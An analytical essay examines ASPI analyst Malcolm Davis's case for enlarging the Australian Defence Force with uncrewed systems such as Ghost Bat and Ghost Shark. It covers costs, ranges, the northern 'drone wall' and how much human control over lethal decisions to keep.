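# Malcolm Davis on uncrewed and autonomous systems for the Australian Defence Force

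## Malcolm Davis and his case for a larger force

Malcolm Davis is a senior analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Since at least 2021 he has argued that the Australian Defence Force (ADF) is too small for a long war with a major power, and that Australia should enlarge it with uncrewed and autonomous systems. According to ASPI, he lectured at Britain's staff college from 2000 to 2007, then spent three years in Australia's Navy Headquarters and a year and a half in the Department of Defence's Strategic Policy Division. He studied Chinese military modernisation at Bond University before joining ASPI in January 2016. The federal government set up the institute in 2001 as a source of outside advice. ASPI controls its own research, but the Department of Defence has long been its largest funder, and defence companies sponsor some of its work.

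Davis starts from official policy. Since 2024 the government has issued a National Defence Strategy every two years. The first adopted a strategy of denial, under which Australia deters attack by making it unlikely that an enemy could project force against the country. Deterrence by punishment, the usual alternative, threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards. The ADF is a small force with a large maritime area to cover. As Davis (2025) summarises the policy in *Aligning for advantage*, it must defend Australia and its immediate region, stop an adversary from coming through the northern approaches, and protect the sea lanes that carry the country's trade.

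An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody on board, whether a person controls it remotely or it largely runs itself. An autonomous system is an uncrewed one that carries out tasks with little human direction. In *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the Australian Parliament's defence subcommittee uses "uncrewed" more narrowly, only for machines under full remote control, but concedes that its witnesses often used the two terms interchangeably. Davis also uses them loosely. The difference matters to his argument because a shortage of people is one of his reasons for wanting drones, and a remotely flown drone still needs a pilot on the ground.

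### The argument

Davis does not set his case out as a list, but it comes apart into five claims:

1. War with a major power, above all China, is becoming more likely.
2. The ADF is very capable but too small to absorb losses.
3. Enlarging it with crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles would cost too much and need people Australia lacks.
4. Autonomous systems can supply the numbers sooner and for less.
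5. Australia should therefore buy them fast and in quantity.

Davis mostly shares the government's view of the danger of war. Its 2024 strategy described an unprecedented military build-up in the region. Range is part of the concern. The analyst Marcus Hellyer, cited by Defence's professional-education website, The Forge, argues that fighters with a combat radius of 1,000 km may have been enough to guard the northern sea and air gap in the 1980s, but China can now strike from 3,000 km away.

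China's build-up is evidence of its capabilities, but leaves its intentions uncertain. The size of the force Australia needs also depends on the kind of war it has to fight. Davis has in mind a long, high-intensity war, while Clark and Byrd, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, expect a narrower attack meant to coerce Canberra or to keep its forces busy while the main fighting goes on elsewhere. Like Davis, they find the present ADF poorly suited to guarding the north, so it would need to change even for the narrower war. But that war would probably use up far fewer aircraft and ships than a long one, and in *Aligning for advantage* Davis gives no figure for the size of force needed.

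### What the fleet amounts to

In this debate, "mass" means the number of platforms and weapons a force can field and keep fielding after losses. Davis complains that Australia has spent decades buying "exquisite" platforms, which are very capable but which it can afford only in small numbers.

Davis's *Future RAAF air combat capability (1)*, published in ASPI's online journal *The Strategist* in August 2024, lists 72 F-35A Lightnings, 24 F/A-18F Super Hornets and 12 Growlers, which attack enemy radars and communications, in the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). That is 108 aircraft, and the government had just cancelled a fourth squadron of F-35s. Davis (2021) had already called the fleet "highly capable but brittle" in *The RAAF and Manned-Unmanned Teaming*. He gives no loss rate, but an arbitrary one illustrates his point. If Australia lost two aircraft a day and could not replace them,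 it would have none left after 54 days and would be unable to mount large operations well before that.

Australia plans a fleet of eight nuclear-powered submarines carrying conventional weapons. The Strategist's *Taking robots and AI to war at sea* (2024) applies a "three to one" rule, under which a navy needs about three submarines to keep one available because the others are in maintenance or training. A fleet of eight would therefore have two or three boats available at any time. Fewer would be available in the first years of the program, because only three to five American Virginia-class submarines are due from 2033, and the later, jointly designed class follows in the 2040s. A fleet of three would have one boat available.

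Few people in the Australian debate dispute that these numbers are small. Open Forum's *Flying high* starts from the same 108 aircraft but concludes, unlike Davis, that Australia should buy more crewed combat aircraft and more tankers to refuel them. Davis rejects this option on grounds of cost and personnel. On cost, he compares the F-35 with the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built in Australia to fly alongside fighters. The Strategist's *How Australia could build a northern wall of drones* puts the F-35 at about US$88 million and the Ghost Bat at a proposed US$8–10 million, so one F-35 costs as much as roughly nine to eleven Ghost Bats. These are purchase prices only, and a Ghost Bat does not do everything an F-35 does.

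The claim about people is weaker. Davis wrote in 2024 that the ratio of staff to machines "needs to be reversed" so that small teams could manage large numbers of uncrewed vessels, but this was a goal. If each drone needs an operator, a maintainer and someone to interpret its images, a country short of sailors will soon be short of drone crews. Ukraine offers some encouragement. Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute says its drone commanders treat uncrewed systems as a way to generate combat power against an enemy whose manpower they cannot match, although Ukraine has assigned whole battalions to fly them.

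### Precise mass

Davis's central idea comes from Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden. Armed forces used to have to choose between many weapons that mostly missed and a few guided ones that mostly hit, because guidance was expensive. Horowitz argues that inexpensive satellites and commercial technology have removed the need to choose, so many more countries can now afford large numbers of accurate weapons. He calls the result "precise mass", and Davis wants the ADF to have it in the air, on land and at sea.

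Oleksandra Molloy, an aviation specialist at the University of New South Wales, told the parliamentary inquiry that a $500 drone can strike a $20 million tank. A Javelin, the guided missile that infantry fire at tanks, can cost more than $200,000. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general who has visited Ukraine repeatedly, warned the same inquiry that the vast majority of short- and medium-range drones never reach their targets. But even if 99 out of 100 $500 drones failed, each hit would cost $50,000, a quarter of the price of a $200,000 missile.

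These economics apply to a small drone flying a few kilometres to reach a tank, and Australia's problem is much bigger.

### What Davis would keep

Davis emphasises cheap drones but has argued for years for keeping fighter pilots as well. When Elon Musk told a US Air Force symposium in 2020 that the era of the fighter jet was over, Davis replied that this "isn't entirely correct" and predicted "a partnership of piloted and autonomous systems", as Defence Connect's *Long time to go before death of manned fighters* reported.

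In *Towards a sixth-generation air combat capability for the RAAF*, Davis (2023) went further and called for a new crewed fighter. "Sixth generation" refers to the aircraft that will follow the F-35, and the American, European and Anglo-Japanese-Italian projects all put a piloted jet at the centre of a network of uncrewed aircraft. Davis wanted Australia to commit to buying such a jet in the 2030s, first to complement the F-35A and eventually to replace it. His 2025 report takes the same position. In it, he treats Ghost Bat and the robot submarine Ghost Shark as the top of a high–low mix, a force that combines a few advanced systems with many cheap ones, and calls for many more of the cheap systems. The government also presents drones as an aid to crewed forces. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *The next decade of investment* (2026), the purpose of expanding the Ghost Bat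 program is to "multiply the lethality and survivability of the crewed fleet".

Davis would give up less. He opposed buying extra F-35s by default, since they would not fix the air force's lack of range. He would stop trying to enlarge the force by adding crewed platforms. He also objects to buying drones the way Australia buys warships, a few at a time and at great expense.

Davis's proposals leave a funding gap. He wants the submarines, a new crewed fighter, the advanced drones and large numbers of cheap ones, while arguing that Australia cannot afford a bigger crewed force. He can fairly say that the new fighter would replace an old one, but *Aligning for advantage* names no crewed program that should shrink to pay for the cheap drones.

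### From a land front to an ocean

Much of the evidence that drones deliver mass comes from Ukraine, where the front is about 1,200 km long and the densest fighting is close to it. After a visit in October 2025, Ryan reported in *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that vehicles can hardly move within 15 km of the line. He asks whether anyone could build up such drone saturation in the Pacific.

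Ryan (2025) argues in *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre* that saturation is possible in confined places such as the Taiwan Strait, but that long empty stretches would separate them. A Pacific force would therefore need a higher proportion of long-range drones, which cost more. Davis accepts that the two theatres differ. Ukraine's drones patrol a zone over land that is 10 to 15 km deep, and he says that an Australian equivalent must emphasise long range and endurance over the sea. He imagines Ghost Bats working 1,200 to 1,850 km from base, about a hundred times the depth of Ukraine's zone and beyond the range of a $500 drone.

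Cheap long-range drones exist, and they are the best evidence for Davis's case. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds in bulk, carries at least 50 kg of explosive and costs no more than US$50,000, according to The Strategist's *To beat cheap drones, Australia must make cheap interceptors*. Russia launched nearly 900 weapons of this class at Ukraine on 24 March 2026, and in this year's war with Iran, defenders sometimes shot Shaheds down with missiles costing US$3.7 million each. Ukraine strikes targets up to 2,000 km away.

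Most of those targets are stationary, however, whereas a fleet approaching Australia would be moving. A propeller-driven Shahed cruises at roughly 180 km/h, so it needs more than eight hours to cover 1,500 km, and in that time a ship making 20 knots can move some 300 km. Some system has to track the ship and update the drone on its position. Satellites are the obvious way to do this, but Ryan expects both sides in a Pacific war to attack each other's. Davis also says that his scheme needs resilient communications and constant surveillance from space. The cost of using large numbers of cheap drones at sea should therefore include that network as well as the drones.

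Ukraine's methods may be more useful to Australia than its equipment. The Strategist's *Learning from Ukraine*, which followed an ASPI conference in June 2026, concedes that Australia's geography is very different and argues that rapid innovation and constant updating still apply. This seems right, and it is a reason to be able to build and change drones quickly, but it does not establish Davis's stronger conclusion that large numbers of them would stop a navy.

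### Do drones replace forces or extend them?

Ryan argues that drones "do not replace human capacity—they extend it". He points out that nearly every Ukrainian brigade has one or two drone battalions, but every brigade has kept three to five infantry battalions because drones cannot hold ground. Uncrewed ground vehicles have disappointed some of the people he spoke to, except for carrying supplies forward and bringing the wounded back. He suspects that counter-drone weapons may catch up, and that drones may never again dominate as they did in 2022 and 2023. He also notes that much of the data analysts use comes from drone units, which are always competing for resources. Ryan has a commercial interest too, as a consultant to defence companies including the drone maker Skydio. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre reaches a similar conclusion about armour: drones have made manoeuvre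 harder but have not removed the need for it.

This evidence supports Davis's insistence that uncrewed systems should complement crewed forces. But it comes from land warfare, and the caution about geography applies here too, since forces at sea don't hold ground. Ukraine has very few warships, yet its naval drones helped reopen its trade routes through the Black Sea, which looks closer to replacing crewed forces than anything Ryan saw at the front. The Black Sea is small and enclosed, and Ukraine also had missiles. Even so, the need for infantry to hold ground doesn't show whether Australia needs as many crewed ships as it plans to buy.

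### Submarines, fighters and the alternatives

Davis's figures could also support an argument for putting drones ahead of submarines. The submarines start arriving in 2033, only two or three of the eight will be available at once, and Australia could not replace one lost during a war, whereas a factory can keep making drones. So far, though, the money has not gone to drones. The Australian Army has no more drone units than it had before the war in Ukraine began, Ryan said in Michael West Media's *Ukraine drone warfare to force Australian reckoning* (2026). Ryan told parliament that the navy should have hundreds of surface and underwater drones to challenge Chinese warships sailing around Australia, though he wants a balance of crewed and uncrewed forces.

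Davis answers that submarines are necessary but not sufficient. He calls it a mistake to reorganise the whole navy around them or to expect them to win a war alone, and he would surround them with uncrewed vessels. This addresses the claim that submarines are useless, but not the stronger objection that they crowd out everything else.

The call in *Flying high* for more fighters and tankers has the clear advantage that these aircraft already exist. But Davis wrote in 2020 that the air force's tankers "paint a massive signature on Chinese radars" and cannot operate in contested airspace, so extra fighters that depend on them would not reach much further in a war. His argument is much weaker if tankers can survive by staying well back.

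Defenders of the submarines could make a better argument from what C2 Robotics, which makes an underwater drone called Speartooth, told the parliamentary inquiry. The company said that mass production of autonomous systems is now the biggest factor in generating military force, and that China is "vastly ahead" at it. If so, a drone force would have Australia competing where China is strongest, whereas a quiet nuclear submarine is one of the few things China still struggles to match. Davis's reply, from 2021, is that relying purely on quality is "rapidly becoming a losing strategy" against an opponent that is gaining in both quality and numbers. He could add that Australia can pursue a strategy of denial without outbuilding China, because it has to outnumber only the forces China can bring to the Arafura Sea and keep supplied there, thousands of kilometres from home.

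## How Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark would work with crewed forces

In Davis's plan for the north, the MQ-28A Ghost Bat would be the first aircraft to meet an attacker. Boeing's Australian arm developed this uncrewed jet with the RAAF. It is a collaborative combat aircraft, or loyal wingman, meaning it fights alongside crewed aircraft and takes direction from people aboard them or on the ground. Armed forces call this crewed–uncrewed teaming. The robot submarine Ghost Shark would play a similar role alongside the navy's crewed submarines, but a crew could not direct it in the same way because radio barely works underwater.

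### How a Ghost Bat and a fighter share the work

A fighter pilot who uses radar to search for the enemy also reveals the fighter's position. Teaming the fighter with a Ghost Bat moves that risk to an uncrewed aircraft. The Ghost Bat flies well ahead, finds a target with its own sensors and sends the position back over a data link, and the fighter can then shoot from further away. Davis wrote in The Strategist in August 2024 that Ghost Bats could scout for warships in the same way and carry out electronic warfare, such as jamming. Alternatively, the Ghost Bat can carry the missile while a crewed aircraft supplies the target's position.

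The RAAF tried this last arrangement on 8 December 2025 over the Woomera range in South Australia. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the Chief of Air Force, described the sequence the next day in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, Sydney* (2025). A crewed Super Hornet picked out a jet-powered target drone and passed the target to an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft. An operator aboard the Wedgetail was in charge of the Ghost Bat and authorised it to engage. The Ghost Bat then fired an AIM-120, the RAAF's standard medium-range air-to-air missile, and destroyed the target. The team went from idea to firing in nine months, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025).

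This test used two crewed aircraft to direct one drone at one target, which doesn't reduce anyone's workload. A demonstration earlier in the year supports Davis's argument better, because one Wedgetail operator controlled two Ghost Bats at once. However, target drones don't return fire, and in a war the crews would also have to keep their data links working while China tried to jam them.

### How Davis's view changed

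When the Ghost Bat prototype first flew in early 2021, Davis saw it as the way to fix the RAAF's shortage of aircraft. He also imagined a family of variants, including a larger "son of loyal wingman" that could be a cheaper alternative to crewed bombers such as the American B-21.

By August 2024 Davis was worried about the Ghost Bat's price. If it became too expensive, he wrote, Australia would "end up back where we started", with a few exquisite aircraft and a brittle force. But in the same article he called for long-range missiles, high performance, long endurance and, ideally, aerial refuelling, which he admitted would raise the price. One solution he suggested was to buy small batches of more specialised designs and update them often.

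In November 2025 Davis argued that a cheaper aircraft, rather than the Ghost Bat, would have to make up the bulk of the force. The Ghost Bat, he wrote in The Strategist, was "costly enough that it can't really be considered expendable". The Forge describes a scale that Britain's Royal Air Force uses to classify drones. Expendable drones last for one mission or a few. "Attritable" ones should survive a mission, but commanders accept losing some. Survivable ones are valuable enough that losing even one matters. Davis had hoped for an aircraft near the middle of this scale, but now places the Ghost Bat closer to survivable. He still wants it at the very front, where losses would probably be heaviest.

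Davis's comparison of one F-35A with nine to eleven Ghost Bats depends on a price that Boeing has yet to achieve. The F-35A is already in mass production, whereas the Ghost Bat's price of US$8–10 million is a proposal. That price matches the government's goal of 10% of the cost of a crewed combat aircraft. But *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the latest order was worth A$754 million (US$534 million) for seven aircraft. That averages US$76 million per Ghost Bat, not far below the US$88 million for an F-35A. The average overstates the cost of building one, because the contract also covers design, development and support, but Australia is still a long way from buying Ghost Bats at the price Davis uses.

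Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, expects larger orders, including exports, to lower the aircraft's cost, which he says would let Australia order more. This is reasonable, but it means someone has to place a large order before the aircraft becomes cheap.

### The northern drone wall

Davis's November 2025 article describes a "drone wall", by which he means layers of aircraft and missiles across Australia's northern approaches. From the outside in, they are:

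1. Ghost Bats far forward, with sensors, jammers and air-to-air missiles, to find and shoot down incoming aircraft, missiles and drones.
2. A larger number of cheaper drones over the Arafura and Timor seas, to intercept whatever gets past the Ghost Bats. Some would carry weapons and others only sensors or jammers.
3. F-35As and Super Hornets, with Wedgetails and tankers, to manage the drones and act as a last defence in the air.
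4. Ground-based missiles and counter-drone weapons around the northern bases, to deal with ballistic missiles, fast cruise missiles and small drones launched from civilian ships nearby.

The same forces could switch to attacking ships or an enemy's forward bases.

The Ghost Bat's range gives a rough idea of how far out the first layer could sit. The RAAF puts that range at more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 km), but this is a ferry range, the distance the aircraft can fly one way. Because a patrol has to return, Davis assumes a combat radius of between a third and a half of that, or about 1,200 to 1,850 km. The top figure is too high, because an aircraft that flew 1,850 km out would have just enough fuel to fly back, with none for patrolling or fighting. Davis himself says the radius must be less than half the ferry range.

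Davis describes Ghost Bats flying from RAAF Base Tindal, in the Northern Territory, to the Molucca and Bismarck seas. On the map, both seas begin roughly 1,600 km from Tindal, so a Ghost Bat with a 1,200 km radius would reach neither. RNZ's *Could NZ plug into Australian 'drone wall' to keep China at bay?* (2025), based on an interview with Davis, puts the outer layer as far as 2,800 km off the coast. Flying that far would require refuelling or a base much further north. Test flights had been far shorter when an RAAF officer gave evidence to the Parliament of Australia. The Ghost Bat had flown about 170 hours in just over 100 flights by then, an average of well under two hours.

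These distances matter because of Chinese bombers. The Forge's essay on collaborative combat aircraft notes that the H-6K bomber can carry six cruise missiles, and that one type it uses has a range of more than 1,500 km. Defenders would have to meet the bomber further out than that to stop it before it fires, and Australia's crewed fighters cannot do so without refuelling. A Ghost Bat with a range near Davis's highest figure might just manage it. One with a range near his lowest figure would arrive too late, leaving the defenders to find up to six missiles instead of one bomber.

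Davis's answer is to refuel the Ghost Bats from other drones, perhaps the MQ-25 Stingray, which would also free the RAAF's crewed tankers to support fighters. But in November 2025, aerial refuelling was only under consideration for the Ghost Bat. Boeing now plans larger wings (D'Urso, 2026, *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat*), which may help with range.

Davis does not say how many Ghost Bats the wall needs. The Molucca and Bismarck seas are about 2,500 km apart. If, for illustration, one Ghost Bat could watch 250 km of that line, and two more were in transit or under repair for each one on patrol, the outer layer would need 30 aircraft. A fleet of ten would keep about three on patrol. The second layer is even harder to estimate because Davis names no aircraft for it and gives no price, though he calls it the mainstay of the wall.

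Bases are another weakness. The Forge reports that wargames at the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, found no way to protect such aircraft on the ground or supply them at scattered airfields. Conroy says Ghost Bats can travel in containers and need only a short runway. This would make them easier to spread across northern Australia, but the RAAF would also have to spread out the fuel, missiles and technicians.

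The drones would not stop ballistic missiles either. A missile fired at Australia from the Chinese mainland would burn its engines at least 4,000 km away, coast above the atmosphere, where no jet can fly, and then come down very fast. Davis accepts this and leaves such missiles to the ground-based layer. If that layer failed at Tindal, the Ghost Bats could lose their runway before they took off.

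All four layers also have to share information. Davis would connect them through commercial satellites in low orbit, but he expects China to attack Australia's command networks at the start of a war. He would therefore let the aircraft act more autonomously when the links fail, so the wall would depend on how much autonomy people are willing to give them.

### Three drones for every fighter

On 9 December 2025, the day after the missile test, Conroy announced A$1.4 billion to move the Ghost Bat from prototypes into production. The money will buy six more Block 2 aircraft, the version intended for operations, and one improved Block 3. It will also pay for further development, sensors, control systems and ground facilities. The RAAF already had eight Block 1 aircraft for testing and had ordered three Block 2s in 2024, so it should have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. Arthur reports that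 Block 3 will have an internal bay for one AIM-120-sized missile or two small bombs. It could therefore fire at an aircraft only once before returning to base, unless it carried more missiles externally, which would make it easier to detect on radar.

Conroy also said the government wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft. The RAAF has 96 F-35As and Super Hornets, so it would need at least 288. Ten aircraft is about 3% of that. At Davis's price, 288 Ghost Bats would cost US$2.3–2.9 billion, as much as 26 to 33 F-35As. At the average price per aircraft in the latest order, they would cost US$22 billion. A journalist asked Conroy when Australia would reach such numbers, and he gave no date.

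He spoke of "uncrewed aerial platforms", however, so the 288 need not all be Ghost Bats. A few dozen Ghost Bats and a couple of hundred cheaper aircraft would meet the ratio and would look much like the first two layers of Davis's wall. But a government could also meet the ratio with small drones that cannot keep up with a fighter, and these would do little to defend the north.

Work on weapons has moved faster than production. By August 2024 the government had decided not to arm the Ghost Bat, although it kept the option open for later versions. Davis argued then that the aircraft was useful unarmed but would never reach its potential without weapons. The missile test came 16 months later. On 1 December 2026, Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported that a Ghost Bat had dropped its first bomb. The aircraft took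 off and flew to the release point autonomously, then hit a ground target after a Boeing operator at a control station authorised the attack. In 2026 the Ghost Bat also became the first collaborative combat aircraft to join a multinational joint exercise, Valiant Shield. Any large order depends on the new factory at Toowoomba in Queensland, which should start work in 2027.

Conroy sees an advantage in arming only some Ghost Bats, because an enemy could not tell which ones carried missiles and would have to treat them all as dangerous. He is probably right, but this also gives the enemy a reason to shoot at the ones that carry only cameras.

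### Robot submarines and the crews they would help

Davis's plan for the sea relies mainly on three uncrewed vessels, the largest of which is Ghost Shark. The American defence company Anduril developed this extra-large autonomous undersea vehicle with Australia's navy and defence scientists for long surveillance and strike missions. The Strategist's *Sharks for filling the moat* puts it at under 12 metres and under 100 tonnes in at least one configuration, compared with 78 metres and 3,100 tonnes for the navy's crewed Collins-class submarines.

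Speartooth, from the Australian company C2 Robotics, is smaller and cheaper than Ghost Shark, with a range of 2,000 km. The Strategist's *Great progress and greater potential* suggests sending large numbers of them forward, expecting that many or most will not come back. Each one could still tie up enemy ships and aircraft that would otherwise hunt crewed submarines. This approach is much closer to Davis's idea of mass than Ghost Shark is.

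The Bluebottle is a surface vessel that runs on solar, wind and wave power. The navy has ordered 15 of them from the Sydney company Ocius, and they already patrol the northern waters. Reports put the cost at A$1–1.2 million each. They carry sensors, including sonar arrays that can listen for submarines.

Davis imagines a 2035 operation in which Ghost Sharks track enemy submarines while Bluebottles and a larger surface drone, the Sea Archer, coordinate their movements by satellite. A swarm of Speartooths then closes in to block a submarine's path. He wants such vessels armed because Australia will have so few crewed submarines available at any time. If an unarmed drone finds an enemy, one of those submarines has to come, and it may be days away. Anduril's Shane Arnott described a more modest role in TWZ's *This Is Australia's New Ghost Shark Unmanned Combat Submarine*. He hoped Ghost Shark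 would take over the "dull, dirty, and dangerous" missions and free the crewed submarines for more complex ones.

These vessels are much harder to command than a Ghost Bat because seawater absorbs most radio waves within a few metres. A submerged vessel can send messages by sound, but this is slow and an enemy may hear it. Coming up to use a radio makes the vessel easier to find. Davis concedes the problem in his 2025 report, where he assigns surface vessels to keep in touch with the undersea ones. Baird Maritime's *AUKUS Pillar Two lunges for an operational capability underwater* describes the same idea, with surface craft acting as communications gateways. A Bluebottle, for example, could pick up a sound signal from below and relay it by satellite. But a surface vessel waiting above a hidden submarine gives an enemy a good idea of where to search, and the connection is cut if the enemy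 sinks the surface vessel.

For this reason, a Ghost Shark probably can't be a wingman to a submarine the way a Ghost Bat can be to a fighter. A commander would give it an area and a task before it left, and might then hear from it only occasionally. Such a Ghost Shark would still be useful for watching a strait, but much less useful for the coordinated hunt Davis describes.

### Arming Ghost Shark

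In September 2025, the government signed a A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, including maintenance and further development, after Anduril had built three prototypes ahead of schedule and within budget. By October 2026, Conroy said, the vessels were "rolling off the line at an increasing rate" and reaching the navy. His statement, reproduced in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026), does not include the number of vessels.

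Conroy presented three payloads for Ghost Shark in Sydney on 19 October 2026, after secret trials. Ghost Shark can carry up to 12 sea mines, supplies for special forces, or Altius aerial drones for reconnaissance and strike, according to eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026). *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) examines a video that shows a 12-tube launcher for the drones. The government also announced work on payloads for Speartooth and the Bluebottle, but did not say which vessel would carry which payload.

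Less than a year earlier, Davis had called the decision to arm such vessels a key step and complained that the navy's strategy implied the navy would consider this "only in the longer term". That complaint is now out of date. The strategy was from 2020, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, had already promised Ghost Shark a strike role when he announced the contract. But Davis had been asking for armed undersea drones since at least January 2024, and the government has now moved towards his position on both Ghost Shark and Ghost Bat.

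Mines suit a vessel that is hard to contact, because a commander can choose the location in advance and the Ghost Shark needs no further instructions once it has laid them. Several Ghost Sharks carrying twelve mines each could make a narrow strait or a harbour mouth dangerous for an enemy fleet without the navy risking a crewed submarine. None of the three payloads is a torpedo, however, so Ghost Shark still lacks an obvious weapon for chasing and sinking the submarines it tracks in Davis's 2035 scenario.

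Swapping payloads also brings risks. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* warns that engineers may update the AI in undersea drones faster than anyone can check that it works safely. Australia, Britain and the United States also certify such software differently, and certification methods are less developed at sea than in aviation. This is a more serious objection to an armed Ghost Shark than to an armed Ghost Bat, because an operator can usually still communicate with a Ghost Bat that misbehaves.

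## How much the machines should decide

In the Ghost Bat's missile test, an operator aboard a Wedgetail authorised one shot at a single target. Davis's drone wall would involve many more aircraft and targets, and China would try to cut the links between drones and their operators. He therefore wants machines to make more of the decisions, though his articles differ on how many.

### Four degrees of control

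Armed forces describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding what to do and acting. Vine (2020), in *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, defined four degrees of human control for Defence, and Davis cites the paper. Suppose a Ghost Bat over the Arafura Sea detects a cruise missile heading for Darwin. The engagement would go differently under each:

- Full human control: an operator flies the Ghost Bat remotely, identifies the missile and fires.
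- Human in the loop: the Ghost Bat flies itself, identifies the missile and prepares to fire, but waits for an operator to approve the shot.
- Human on the loop: the Ghost Bat goes ahead and fires without approval, while an operator watches and can stop it.
- Human starts the loop: before take-off, a commander sets where the Ghost Bat will patrol, for how long and what it may shoot at. It then finds the missile and fires with no further human involvement.

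With a human in the loop, the Ghost Bat needs the operator's approval to fire, whereas with a human on the loop it fires unless the operator stops it.

Armed forces accepted some machine decisions long before modern AI. A simple sea mine works without supervision once a crew has laid it, and some air-defence systems have a self-defence mode in which they fire at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator overrides them.

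One aircraft can also combine several degrees of control. In Vine's example, an uncrewed aircraft chooses its own position on patrol, and its operator can correct what it has identified. It fires only after the operator confirms that the rules of engagement, the orders on when to use force, allow it. *Principles into Practice*, which discusses British policy on military AI, notes that "in the loop" is ambiguous until people specify which loop they mean. The phrase can describe both a general who approves an air campaign and an operator who approves one missile.

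### What Davis has written

Thorn and Kadib (2021), in *RAAF should eye AI integration to beef up capability*, reported an early version of Davis's view. He argued that AI in a fighter's cockpit would allow closer oversight of loyal wingmen and leave the pilot free to follow the wider battle. He thought this would ease the limits that rules of engagement place on autonomous systems, including future lethal ones. He left it unclear whether the pilot or the AI would supervise the wingmen.

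In January 2024 Davis wrote in The Strategist that small teams should supervise large numbers of naval drones. People would be "strictly 'on the loop'" as managers, but human oversight would remain essential for major decisions such as using lethal force. Davis did not say whether "oversight" meant approving each attack or only being able to stop one.

He went further that August in an article on the Ghost Bat for The Strategist. "It's time to let the machine take control," he wrote, with people stepping in only when needed. He did not repeat his point about lethal force, although he argued in the same article that the Ghost Bat should carry weapons.

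In December 2025 Davis described autonomous systems as working "with only minimal human oversight". He also accepted "starting the loop" as an alternative to being on the loop, provided this met Australia's legal and ethical obligations. This goes further than the slogan about letting the machine take control, because under Vine's definition nobody has to supervise the machine once it starts.

Davis called those obligations unavoidable, but said that meeting them, together with cautious development, slows the adoption of autonomous systems. He wants faster adoption that still meets the obligations. He names no project that legal work has delayed, and Ghost Shark, which began development in 2022, received a production contract in 2025 under the same law.

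Still, he may be right about weapons with more autonomy. Australia must review the legality of every new weapon, and Vine concedes that Defence's usual tests don't suit systems whose behaviour changes as they take in new data. Designers can avoid part of this problem by preventing weapons from learning during operations. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, says in Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI 'killer drones' while resisting global ban* that most designers already do this.

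### The silicon commander

Davis would also give AI a role in headquarters. His imagined 2035 operation includes a "silicon commander", an AI that tests decisions against live intelligence and advises the human commanders. It also manages crewed and autonomous forces at machine speed, and in that role it may make decisions itself rather than leave them to a person.

Vine separates command, or deciding what forces should achieve, from control, or working out how to achieve it, and says only humans should command but machines may control. By these definitions, Davis's AI is mostly a controller, despite its name. But the distinction is hard to maintain in a fast battle, because an AI that chose which drones attacked which ships would be making many of the decisions that matter.

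Defence officials describe a smaller role for AI. At an Australian Department of Defence (2026) press conference in August, the chief defence scientist, Tanya Monro, called AI "a tool in the hands of the expert". The officials Veñegas interviewed in *From hardware to algorithms* also wanted AI to support human judgement rather than replace it.

But even a system that only gives advice can end up making the decisions if nobody has time to question it. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander who must answer for AI targeting recommendations that he or she cannot fully audit, with ninety seconds to decide on each. Baker warns that people also tend to favour whatever an automated system suggests.

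In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, Turillazzi proposes a "slow mode" for crises. The software would need stronger evidence before making a recommendation and would have to show how uncertain the recommendation was. This would help in a standoff lasting days, but not when a missile is three minutes away.

### Can a person approve every shot?

Davis's most obvious reason for delegating more to machines is speed. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h covers 50 km in 200 seconds. If a Ghost Bat detected one missile at that distance, an operator would have time to approve a shot. If 20 arrived together, the operator would have ten seconds for each. With 100, the operator would have two seconds for each, and approval would be a formality.

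A person can't approve each lethal act separately when a large swarm is fighting at machine speed. An operator could instead approve a group of shots in advance, such as shots at any missile that enters a certain area in the next five minutes. The operator would still make a real decision, but it would be closer to starting the process than to controlling each step.

The case for speed is strongest against missiles and most drones, where the moral stakes are lowest because nobody is aboard. It is much weaker for attacks on crewed ships. A ship making 20 knots needs almost three hours to travel 100 km, which is usually enough time for a person to check the target. Davis doesn't distinguish between these cases. He puts people on the loop, which means they no longer approve each attack, but he doesn't say how many engagements one person should supervise or how long they should have to stop a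 shot.

Davis's second reason is the shortage of people. If Australia had the 288 uncrewed aircraft that its ratio of three to one implies, and a third were airborne, each shift would need 48 operators with one for every two aircraft, but only ten with one for every ten. The saving comes from letting the aircraft fly themselves and sort through their own sensor data. A few people can still approve the shots, unless there are many at once. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the Parliament of Australia that the Ghost Bat is helping to reduce the pressure on the air force's people, although "we always have a person in control of it".

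### When the links fail

Davis's third reason is that greater use of AI would limit the damage from a Chinese attack on Australia's command networks. A drone that can navigate and fight alone is certainly more useful after such an attack than one that needs constant instructions.

But a supervisor also needs a link to the drone. If China cuts it, a person on the loop can no longer stop the drone, which then operates as if a human had only started the loop. Davis's safeguard therefore fails in the situation he gives as a reason for relying on it.

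Baker makes a similar objection to keeping a human in the loop. He says this requires a reliable link, and that anyone who has one "might just as well use a remotely piloted system". That goes too far, since approving a shot takes only a brief message, whereas flying an aircraft remotely takes a continuous connection and an operator's full attention. But losing the link is more dangerous with a human on the loop than in it, because the drone may carry on shooting.

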